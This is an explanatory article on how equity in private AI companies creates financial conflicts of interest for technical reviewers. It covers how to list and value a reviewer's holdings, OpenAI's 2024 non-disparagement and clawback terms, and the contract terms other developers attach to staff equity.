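# Equity in private AI companies as a conflict of interest for technical reviewers

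## Why a former employee's shares matter when that person reviews the company

A technical reviewer judges an AI company's models, research or safety claims for a review board, a government body or an independent evaluator. Many people able to do this learned how at the companies they now review. Those companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity (any ownership claim on the company), and people who leave usually keep what they have earned. A reviewer may therefore own part of the company under review, often in a form that is hard to sell, and may lose money if the review is unfavorable.

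### Who reviews frontier AI systems

Frontier systems are the most capable models of their day, and only a handful of companies build them. Governments check some of these models through specialist institutes, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is much weaker. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, run their own tests by agreement with the developers, and some may soon do so from inside the companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the papers Anthropic filed for its stock market listing that the company would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the firm.

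Companies also set up their own oversight bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leadership on decisions about risk, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". So Anthropic treats having no financial stake in the company as a qualification for overseeing it.

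The trust can recruit people from a wide range of backgrounds. Christopher Stubbs, the member it added in October 2026, is a Harvard physicist, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not much like an AI safety body. Model testers need more specialized knowledge. They have to know how developers train such systems, how a model can pass a test without having the property the test is meant to measure, and which internal records to ask for. Most of that knowledge is inside the companies, because the largest training runs happen there and the companies publish only part of what they learn.

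Some technical reviewers used to work at AI companies. Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. An appointing body can't tell from someone's work history whether they own shares, and can only find out by asking. But barring everyone who has worked at a frontier company would exclude many of the people who have seen a frontier model being built.

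### How AI companies pay in equity

The simplest kind of equity is a share, a portion of ownership whose value moves with the company's. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, before a set date. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met. At private companies, these conditions often include a sale or listing of the company as well as a period of employment. Before it reorganised in 2025, OpenAI for years granted staff profit participation units, an unusual form of equity that gave them a claim on part of the company's future profits instead of ordinary stock.

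The form of equity a reviewer holds matters because an option can lose value much faster than a share. Suppose a reviewer holds options with a strike price of $50 when shares are worth $80, so each option is worth $30 if exercised today. If the share price falls to $60, the shares lose a quarter of their value, while the options fall to $10 each and lose two-thirds.

Staff earn equity over time, on a schedule set in the grant. Equity they have earned is called vested, though conditions may still attach to it, and some contracts let the company cancel it. The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, shows why a reviewer's full work history matters. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that staff there had to stay six months for their stock to vest. He therefore left with no Anthropic equity, and said he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation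 of the company. But he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He would have a direct stake if he reviewed OpenAI, and if he reviewed Anthropic, a harsh finding might help him because he would own part of a competitor.

A private company's shares are also hard to sell, because they have no open market and the company usually controls who may buy them. Staff and former staff often have to wait for a tender offer, a company-approved sale in which holders may sell a limited number of shares at a set price within a set period. Even after the company goes public, earlier holders commonly face a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell, though Anthropic let its staff sell a tenth of their shares on the first day.

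As of early December 2026, two of the leading developers have recently gone public. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that listed long ago. OpenAI is the large exception. By June it had filed confidential paperwork but not settled on a date, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), and it appears not to have listed since.

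The sums can be very large. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth a total of $232 billion when the company listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early staff probably hold far more and recent arrivals far less.

### What counts as a conflict

The US Institute of Medicine gave a widely used definition of a conflict of interest in a 2009 report on medical research. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. Here the primary interest is an accurate review. The conflict is financial when the secondary interest is money, as it is when the reviewer's finding could change the value of something the reviewer owns.

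The definition concerns a reviewer's circumstances, so even an honest reviewer can meet it. Someone who holds a thousand shares and reports every fault in the model has still worked under an actual conflict, because the finding could have changed the value of those shares. An apparent conflict exists when the situation would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt the reviewer, although the reviewer has no such interest. For example, a reviewer who sold every share last month can no longer lose money because of the finding, but a reader who learns of the old holding may wonder whether it affected the review.

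Money is only one of a former employee's ties to the company. A former employee may also feel loyal to old colleagues, have friends among them, or hope to return. These ties can bias a reviewer's judgement too, and selling the shares does not remove them. This point came up when Karnofsky, who is married to the president of Anthropic, announced a new post in AI policy in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as selling equity. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of it. He added that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that a sale would change little because he could not claim impartiality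 while married to the company's president, "equity or no".

That last reason is persuasive for a marriage but applies poorly to most former employees, whose remaining ties are looser. For someone who left three years ago and sees old colleagues twice a year, the shares may well be the strongest remaining link to the company.

### From an adverse finding to the reviewer's loss

An unfavorable review could reduce the value of the reviewer's own shares. If the reviewer reports that a model is dangerous, or that the company's evidence of safety is too weak, the company or a regulator may delay or restrict the release. Investors would then expect less revenue, or expect it later, and pay less for the shares. If the company is private, the lower price would appear in the next funding round or tender offer.

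Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, made this argument about staff inside the companies. Nearly all of them, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if their employer stopped building and releasing models. The people responsible for warning of danger could therefore lose large sums by doing so. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take another $600 million a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations, so the cost would be far lower. The proposal is also relevant to outside review, since an evaluator paid in cash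 would have no shares from that job if they later joined a review board.

A rough formula shows what the size of the incentive depends on:

expected loss = value of the holding × fall in the share price if the release slips × added chance of a slip because of the finding

A reviewer with 20,000 shares at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November, has a holding worth $1.66 million. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, a figure chosen only for this example, the reviewer would lose $83,000. A finding that raises the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points would therefore give the reviewer an expected loss of $8,300. If the reviewer can block the release outright, the expected loss from doing so is close to the full $83,000. The same shares are therefore a much bigger problem when the reviewer has a veto than when the reviewer is one of twenty advisers whose report the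 company may ignore.

Each step can also fail. The company may go ahead with the release, or the delay may be too short for investors to care. Investors may never learn of a confidential finding, and a private company's share price may go months without an update. By then, too much else has happened for anyone to trace a price change to one review.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. An analyst explained in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a safety failure can reach investors as legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. A reviewer with shares has reason to fear slower deployment, but the other losses are reasons to want the fault found before release, especially for someone who cannot sell for a year and will still own the shares when the problem becomes public. A long-term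 holder might rationally favour a strict review. It would be unwise to rely on this, though, because the loss from a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while the accident it prevents might never have happened.

Some reviewers have a weaker form of the same interest. Dina reported that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so a reviewer with Amazon or Alphabet shares has a small indirect stake in Anthropic, as does almost anyone with a broad stock fund. These reviewers would usually lose only a trivial amount from a single finding, and treating every index fund as a conflict would rule out almost every candidate.

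### The dispute over Joe Carlsmith's equity

The fullest public argument about this conflict of interest concerned someone joining a company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was moving from a grant-making foundation to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models and write the specification for their behavior. He wrote that equity might make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but he accepted that some risk of distortion would remain. He already owned shares in listed companies whose fortunes follow AI.

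In a comment, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking the equity at all. Scholl argued that, as a basic precaution, someone evaluating how Claude should behave ought not to stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe. He would have liked such people to give up AI shares in general, but thought a stake in one's own employer was much worse, because staff can do far more to move its value. Carlsmith had made nearly the same point in a footnote, writing that a person who influences a company's safety decisions directly affects how it trades safety against the value of its equity.

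Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, and that refusing the equity would go far towards removing it and would let outsiders see that this particular bias was absent. But he also wanted to weigh the good he could do by donating the money, and the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He added that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. He was unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff were expected to give up equity, without getting anything in its place, he thought safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making the models more capable. He decided to accept the shares for now and to give them up later if his view changed.

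An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion went further and said that equity hardly affected his decisions. He had pledged half of his shares to charity. His colleagues held vastly more, much of it likely to go to causes he supported, so he would want the company to prosper even if he owned nothing. He could not recall thinking about his shares when arguing for something commercially costly, and he believed that his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, so his not recalling such thoughts proved little. The employee granted that outsiders might reasonably doubt him.

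His point about colleagues' donations is better than it first looks, but it shows that much of the motive may remain after a reviewer sells his own shares. It gives no reason to think the motive is weak. An appointing body can also ask a candidate for a list of shareholdings, but it cannot examine what he notices in his own mind.

One argument for letting reviewers keep their equity is that a warning may be more believable from someone who loses money by giving it. A commenter on Scholl's earlier post called this the strongest objection he knew to paying evaluators in cash, though he still favoured cash. The reply in that thread was that a company should act on the estimate of the risk, and that its system for managing risk is already broken if its response depends on how much the warning cost the person who gave it. Any gain in credibility also applies only when the reviewer does raise the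 alarm. A clean report from a shareholder becomes harder to believe, because the public cannot tell whether the model was safe or the reviewer was reluctant to report a problem.

Carlsmith was going to depend on Anthropic for his salary and work among its staff, so refusing the shares would have removed only part of the pressure on him. A former employee on an outside review board no longer draws a salary from the company or works among its staff, so the shares are a larger part of the problem and giving them up would achieve more.

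## Listing and valuing what a reviewer holds

If an appointing body asks a candidate "Do you own shares in the company?", someone with millions of dollars at stake may truthfully say no, because they hold only stock options and restricted stock units. The $232 billion that Compton reported for Anthropic's staff consists entirely of these holdings and leaves out any shares that staff already own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the company's final prospectus listed options over about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. Multiplying both by the listing price of $83 gives the $232 billion, before subtracting the strike prices that staff must pay to exercise their options.

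A US government ethics regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, defines "financial interest" broadly enough to include contingent ownership and any right to acquire an interest, such as a stock option. Review bodies outside government can use the same definition.

### What to ask

The body should first list the companies whose value the review could affect: the company under review, its main rivals and any publicly traded company that owns a large part of it. It should then send questions about all of them to the candidate, before the candidate sees any confidential material, and ask for answers as of a stated date.

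1. Do you own shares or profit units in any of these companies? How many, and of what class?
2. Do you have options that you have not exercised? For each grant, give the number, the strike price, the expiry date and how many have vested.
3. Do you have restricted stock units or other awards that still depend on a condition, such as a listing or sale of the company?
4. Do you have a stake through a venture fund, an investment syndicate, a holding company or another pooled vehicle, or a right to part of such a fund's profits?
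5. Have you promised any of this equity to charity, borrowed against it or agreed to sell it later?
6. Do you have any investment that would gain if one of these companies lost value?
7. Has any of these companies promised you a future grant, bonus, job or consulting contract, or discussed one with you?
8. Does your spouse, partner or child have any of these interests, or does a trust that you or they set up, manage or benefit from?
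9. Do you work for, or help to run, an organization that has any of them?
10. Roughly what part of your household's wealth do these interests make up: less than a tenth, up to half, or more than half?

The last question is intrusive, and US officials do not have to answer it on their disclosure forms. It is still worth asking, because losing $200,000 means much less to someone with $20 million in other savings than to someone whose shares are nearly all they have.

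Options are easy to forget. Many companies give people who leave about 90 days to exercise vested options before they lapse, but some allow years, so a candidate who left long ago may still hold some. A candidate may also leave out restricted stock units from a former employer, calling them unvested because the company has not yet gone public. The body should count these units if the candidate has already worked long enough to earn them.

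*Appendix B*, a set of answers from the US Office of Government Ethics (OGE), describes an official who owns part of an investment company, which owns part of a venture fund with stakes in three businesses. The official must list all three businesses. Officials need not list the holdings of an ordinary mutual fund, which has many investors, an independent manager and shares that anyone can buy. That exception would not cover a private syndicate that twenty friends formed to buy into one AI company. Fund managers, and sometimes the researchers who advise them, may also have carried interest, a right to part of the fund's profits. OGE treats every carried interest as worth more than $1,000, so officials must always report it.

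Shares pledged to charity should count in full for as long as they remain in the reviewer's name. The reviewer may be able to withdraw the pledge, and many people care how much their chosen charity receives. If the reviewer has already moved the shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor can only recommend how to spend the money, the body should list them separately. The reviewer can no longer profit personally from those shares but may still want the fund to grow. Borrowing against shares is more worrying, because a fall in the price could force the reviewer to repay the loan at once.

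The list should include rivals because a candidate may, like Coxon, still own part of an earlier employer. It should also include future rewards. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned about assessors whose bonuses depend on an AI company's results and assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An offer from a private AI company normally includes equity, so a reviewer discussing a job there may own nothing yet but could lose the whole grant by writing a harsh report. The body should therefore repeat its questions during a long review and ask the reviewer to report any job offer, tender offer or new grant when it happens.

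### Whose holdings count

Under the US conflict-of-interest statute, OGE treats an asset owned by an official's spouse or minor child as the official's own. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) extends this to the assets of the official's general partner and of any organization the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee. A reviewer who works for a foundation with a large stake in an AI company could therefore have a conflict even if they own no shares themselves.

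Officials must also report the assets of dependent children on the disclosure forms. A 20-year-old student may be dependent without being a minor, so the safest course is to ask about both dependent and minor children. A body outside government should also ask about unmarried partners, who fall into neither group, because a couple who share a home and its costs have much the same interest in the shares whether or not they have married.

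Trusts need a separate question because early employees sometimes move shares into a family trust while the price is low, to reduce the tax when they pass the shares on. An employee who did this years ago may no longer think of the shares as theirs, even though their children will receive them.

### Which documents to request

The candidate's answers will contain honest mistakes, so the body should ask for the supporting documents. It needs the grant notice for every award, which gives the type of equity, the number of units, the strike price and the vesting schedule. The company's equity plan sets the general rules, including what happens to an award when someone leaves and who may buy the shares. Exercise records show how many options the holder turned into shares, and when. The exit agreement may have changed any of these terms, and may let the company cancel the equity or restrict what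 the holder can say. The latest holder statement, which many companies provide online, gives the current balance.

The numbers should then add up:

options now = options granted − options lapsed − options exercised

shares now = options exercised + other shares received − shares sold or given away

A hypothetical reviewer left a private AI company 18 months ago. The grant notices cover 30,000 options. Of these, 25,000 had vested when the reviewer left, and the other 5,000 lapsed. The exercise records show that the reviewer turned 20,000 options into shares and has sold none. The holder statement should list 20,000 shares and 5,000 vested options. If it lists only 15,000 shares, the body should ask what happened to the other 5,000, since they may now belong to a spouse or a trust.

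A mismatch often has an innocent cause. The company may have split its stock, replacing each share with several smaller ones and reducing the strike prices to match. A former OpenAI employee's oldest documents may describe profit participation units. If so, the body needs the record of what those units became after the company reorganized.

### What US officials report on the disclosure forms

The US government has two standard forms for listing financial holdings, and they differ greatly in how much they reveal about equity in private companies. Senior officials file Form 278e, which the public can obtain. Many less senior officials whose work involves contracts, grants, regulation or audits file Form 450, which is confidential. Outside experts appointed as special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days a year, usually file Form 450 too.

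On OGE Form 278e, an official reports shares from a past job if they were worth more than $1,000 at the end of the reporting period or produced more than $200 in income during it. If the company is private, the official also describes its line of business. The same thresholds apply to options, restricted stock and restricted stock units, and the official must state whether each award has vested. Restricted stock units are normally valued as the same number of shares, even before they vest. A separate part of the form covers continuing arrangements with the former employer, such as taking part in its option plan, and another covers equity from a spouse's job.

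OGE lets officials report hard-to-value options in two ways. They can give the number of shares, the strike price, the expiry date and any future vesting date, with a note that they could not readily find the value. Or they can use an accepted formula such as Black-Scholes, which estimates an option's value from the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how sharply its price tends to move. An option can be worth a lot even when its strike price is above the share price. Suppose a share is worth $180 and an option to buy it at $190 has five years left. Exercising the option today would lose $10, but with an interest rate of 4% and annual volatility of 70%, Black-Scholes values it at about $107, because the share price has years to rise.

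For most other assets, the official ticks a value band instead of giving an exact figure. The bands, which CustomsMobile reprints from the federal regulation, are very wide at the top. One runs from $1 million to $5 million and the next from $5 million to $25 million. These upper bands apply only to assets the official owns alone or jointly with a spouse or dependent child. If the spouse alone owns $40 million of stock, the official can report it as more than $1 million.

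Officials can also choose among several valuation methods. They may use a good-faith estimate, the purchase price or a recent appraisal, under wording that goes back at least to the Code of Federal Regulations (2003). The current rule in the eCFR also accepts the year-end book value of unlisted stock, or any other recognized indication of value. Someone who paid $5 each for 10,000 shares could arguably report them as worth $50,000, even if investors now pay $200 a share, which would put their true value closer to $2 million.

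Form 450 contains even less information, because officials do not have to report asset values or income amounts on it, according to OGE's page *Confidential Financial Disclosure*. A reviewer with 50 shares could make the same entry as one with 50,000. An ethics official can and should ask for more detail, because several legal limits depend on the holding's value.

So neither form is a good model for a review body's own inventory. The body should ask how many shares and options the reviewer holds and what the options' strike prices are, then value the holdings itself. It can then update the valuation whenever the share price changes, without asking the reviewer again.

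### Why a private share has three prices

Anyone can look up the single price of a share in a listed company. For a private developer such as OpenAI, the body may find three prices for what looks like the same share.

The highest price for a share is usually the one investors paid in the latest funding round, which is also the one in the headlines. For example, Anthropic (2026) noted on its news page that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. Such a valuation normally treats every share as worth the same as the newest ones. But investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, whose owners are repaid first if the company is sold cheaply, while employees have common stock, which lacks this protection.

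Suppose investors own 10 million preferred shares that they bought at $200 each, and staff and founders own 30 million common shares. Pricing every share at $200 gives a headline value of $8 billion. If a buyer then pays only $4 billion for the company, the investors first take back their $2 billion, and the common shareholders divide the rest, about $67 a share. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) studied 135 American private companies with headline values above $1 billion and estimated that the headline price overstated the value of common shares by 56% on average. At that average, if preferred stock sold for $200 a share, common stock would be worth about $128.

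The tender price is what buyers pay staff and former staff in a tender offer. It is often lower than the preferred price, though strong demand can close the gap. It comes from real sales of the kind of equity a former employee owns. Its main weakness is that tender offers limit how much people can sell, so the reviewer probably could not have sold everything at that price. It can also be a year or more out of date.

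The lowest value is usually the 409A valuation, an appraisal of the common stock named after a section of the US tax code. Companies commission one to set the strike price of new options without exposing staff to tax penalties, and they normally renew it at least once a year. An appraiser first values the whole business. NASPP's *fair value guide for private company equity awards* describes the usual methods, which are adding up expected future cash flows at a discount or comparing the company with similar listed companies or recent takeovers. According to the guide, appraisers should leave out assumptions about future funding rounds or the price at a listing. The appraiser then divides the value between preferred and common stock and applies a discount to the common stock because it is hard to sell. The size of that discount is a matter of judgement, and the IRS, the US tax authority, wrote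 a guide to help its staff assess such discounts.

The tender price is the best measure of a conflict of interest because it is closest to what the reviewer could get. The preferred price is a useful upper estimate, and it becomes more realistic as a listing approaches, since preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists. If there has been no recent tender offer, the body should give a range from the appraisal to the preferred price. The appraisal is the right figure for setting strike prices and calculating the tax on exercising an option, but on its own it is a poor guide to a conflict because it leaves out the listing at a much higher price that many holders are waiting for.

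### What the example reviewer could lose

Suppose the invented reviewer's 5,000 options have a strike price of $10 and several years left before they expire. Suppose also that investors recently paid $200 a share for preferred stock, buyers paid $180 in the last tender offer, and the latest appraisal put the common stock at $120. Each option is worth the share price minus the $10 needed to exercise it.

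| Price used | Per share | 20,000 shares | 5,000 options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock | $200 | $4,000,000 | $950,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Tender offer | $180 | $3,600,000 | $850,000 | $4,450,000 |
| Appraisal | $120 | $2,400,000 | $550,000 | $2,950,000 |

Simple subtraction is accurate enough here because the strike price is so low. At the tender price and with the same assumptions as before, Black-Scholes would add only about $11,000 to the value of the options.

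The choice of price changes the total by $2 million but would not change the reviewer's Form 278e. At any of the three prices, the shares fall in the $1 million to $5 million band and the options in the $500,000 to $1 million band.

If an adverse finding cut the tender price by 5%, from $180 to $171, the reviewer would lose $9 on each of 25,000 shares and options, or $225,000 in total. A body that used the appraisal instead would estimate the loss from a 5% fall at $150,000.

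At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, the fee for three working weeks of review would be $30,000, less than a seventh of the possible loss. If the reviewer is one of several advisers, and the finding raises the chance of that 5% fall by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is $22,500, still three-quarters of the fee. The reviewer receives the fee whatever the finding, so a larger fee would not reduce the expected loss from a harsh report.

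## Checking whether the company can cancel the shares or silence the holder

A company that can cancel a reviewer's equity can punish that reviewer alone, whereas a fall in the share price affects every holder and happens only if investors react to the review. The appointing body therefore has to read the candidate's contracts as well as value the holding.

The example reviewer from the previous section has equity worth $4.45 million at the tender price. A 5% fall in that price would cost the reviewer $225,000, while cancellation would cost the full amount. A one-in-twenty chance of cancellation is therefore about as bad, on average, as a certain 5% fall. If the company instead forces the reviewer to sell the equity back at the appraised $120 a share, rather than the $180 that buyers paid in the tender offer, the reviewer loses $60 on each of 25,000 shares and options, or $1.5 million.

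A clawback is a contract term that lets a company cancel or buy back vested equity. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticize a company, even truthfully. If a reviewer has signed only a non-disparagement clause, the company must sue and win before the reviewer pays anything. If the company can also claw back equity for breaking that clause, it can take the equity first and leave the reviewer to sue for its return.

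### The OpenAI exit papers

In exit papers that Vox published in May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff's equity conditional on their silence. On joining, staff had agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose the profit participation units they had already earned. This requirement attracted little attention because a general release is normally just a promise not to bring legal claims against an employer. But OpenAI's release also banned leavers from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from telling anyone about the ban. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave leavers seven days to sign and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.

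A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, reproduced the main terms. People leaving the company promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. If they broke the promise, they owed OpenAI all the damages it might suffer. A report telling a review board that OpenAI had tested a model badly could arguably break it. The reviewer could answer that they wrote the report to inform the board, not to harm OpenAI's reputation, but few people would want to make that argument in court with no limit on what they might owe.

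The founding papers of the company that managed OpenAI's equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described another power, to buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had reported the fair market value of their new units to the tax authorities as $0. Such units normally start at zero because they only give a claim on future profits, but they can become very valuable later. Former staff therefore asked whether they could lose their units for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never bought anyone out at $0.

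Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for the cancellation terms and said he had not known about them. Vox then found his signature on the founding papers, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the terms went back to 2019. Even if both men were sincere, reading the contract is more reliable than accepting an executive's assurance.

OpenAI also made a subtler threat when one departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. It sent new papers that threatened to exclude him from future tender offers instead of cancelling his units. Tender offers were the only practical way to sell, so he might have kept his units for years without being paid for them. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

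In at least two tender offers, OpenAI let former staff sell only $2 million of equity each, compared with $10 million for current staff, and former staff usually had to wait months longer to sell. People who had joined competitors could sell only in separate private deals. According to CNBC, OpenAI said the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information, some of which it did not want competitors to see. That concern is reasonable, but a company could use the same argument to exclude a reviewer who works for an evaluator or a government.

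Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticize the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He estimated that the units he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and told the New York Times that they were worth roughly $1.7 million. A month later, OpenAI promised not to cancel the vested units of anyone who had refused to sign, so he appears to have kept his. But he did not know this when he refused, and Vox found that most departing employees signed. An appointing body can't assume that candidates will risk most of their savings.

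The Canaries post estimated that more than 500 former staff might have signed. Some former staff had moved into safety evaluation or policy, including Christiano, who was then at the US AI Safety Institute, but the post did not establish whether he had signed. Barnes, the founder of METR, had signed, and she wrote in a comment that she had always assumed the agreement allowed reasonable, factual criticism and could not recall the penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics, and the wish to look like a neutral expert did more to keep researchers quiet.

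Another commenter doubted that the agreements mattered much in official roles, because evaluators usually avoid attacking companies in public anyway. Someone replied that evaluators sometimes have to speak out, and that a hidden personal reason to stay silent is a serious problem when they do. Barnes's account suggests that the clause was not the main reason evaluators held back. But while the agreement was secret, she could not have fully answered an appointing body's questions about it.

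### What OpenAI changed

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former staff in writing on 23 May 2024 that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. The company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual. A mutual clause also stops the company from criticizing the former employee. People usually have to negotiate for one, so senior staff who left after a dispute are probably the most likely to have it. They may also know more than most about how the company makes decisions.

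The exception still applied in July, when OpenAI answered questions from a group of senators, according to NDTV (2024). But the following month, two members of Congress wrote to Altman and summarized that answer as voiding the clauses for all current and former staff (Warren and Trahan, 2024). A candidate with a mutual clause should not rely on this broader summary.

OpenAI's emails to former staff also differed. One said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while another released the recipient only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff. A company that merely does not intend to enforce a promise can change its mind later. Barnes was also unsure of the legal status of an email from OpenAI, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change.

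In June 2024 OpenAI gave current and former staff the same sales limit in tender offers, let people who worked for competitors take part and promised not to enforce the forced buyback, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to a sale to the investor SoftBank that winter. Current staff still come first if holders want to sell more than investors will buy. For example, if investors want $6 billion of equity and current staff sell all $5 billion they offer, former staff offering $3 billion can sell only a third of it.

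The senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI answered only that it would not cancel vested equity. The omission still matters because OpenAI remains private and holders still depend on tender offers, the latest of which Calcalist reported in August 2026. The 2024 promises also refer to "vested units", and the company has since reorganized, so a former employee should ask OpenAI to confirm that the promises cover whatever replaced those units.

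### The other developers by the end of 2026

Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements until 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and wrote that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one could say so. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, Anthropic promised that any future clause would allow people to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. The promise might not cover a reviewer's findings on subjects other than safety, such as a finding that Anthropic had exaggerated a model's usefulness.

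Anthropic's stock market listing in November weakened its hold over former staff. Once the lock-up ends, people who own ordinary listed shares can sell them without waiting for a tender offer. Unexercised options remain subject to the company's equity plan. Listed companies must file their main equity plans with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so an appointing body can read Anthropic's plan without asking anyone for it. Under US stock exchange rules, Anthropic must now also recover certain incentive pay from executives after some accounting errors. This clawback should not worry a reviewer, because criticizing the company cannot trigger it.

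For candidates from xAI, the body should check the terms attached to shares in its owner, SpaceX. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could ban people from tender offers for breaking company policy or for "an act of dishonesty against the company". It also reported that SpaceX could buy back, for $0, the shares of someone it had dismissed for cause, meaning serious misconduct. SpaceX has since listed, so a ban from tender offers would now do little harm, but the right to buy back shares could still matter if it survived the listing. The body should read the grant papers and ask why the candidate left. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in 2026, claiming that it had fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns. A buyback right limited to misconduct gives a critic little protection if the company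 can dismiss the critic and call the reason misconduct.

Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which they can sell on the open market, but some have contracts that ban criticism for life. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that researchers there asked Google to remove the clauses in November 2026. Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former staff and that new staff sign different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The old contracts remain in dispute. Google could change its practice, so a former employee bound by the ban still needs a release before reviewing a Google model.

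A dispute at Meta shows that companies do enforce these clauses. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, and Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She had signed the non-disparagement agreement when she joined, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*. Meta argues that she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. An appointing body should therefore ask for the agreements a reviewer signed both on joining and on leaving a company. Wynn-Williams has written that she now rehearses sentences before she says them, in case a word brings another legal letter. A reviewer with the same worry could easily soften a report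 without the company doing anything.

### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Several laws limit what a company can do to someone who speaks up, but most protect reports to the authorities about illegal conduct. A technical reviewer more often has to report that a legal product is dangerous, and may need to do so in public.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements that discouraged clients from going to the SEC. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements broke the rule. According to Warren and Trahan, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff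 needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. A reviewer could rely on the rule to tell the SEC that a company had misled investors about a model's safety. The rule would not cover a report to a review board or a published article.

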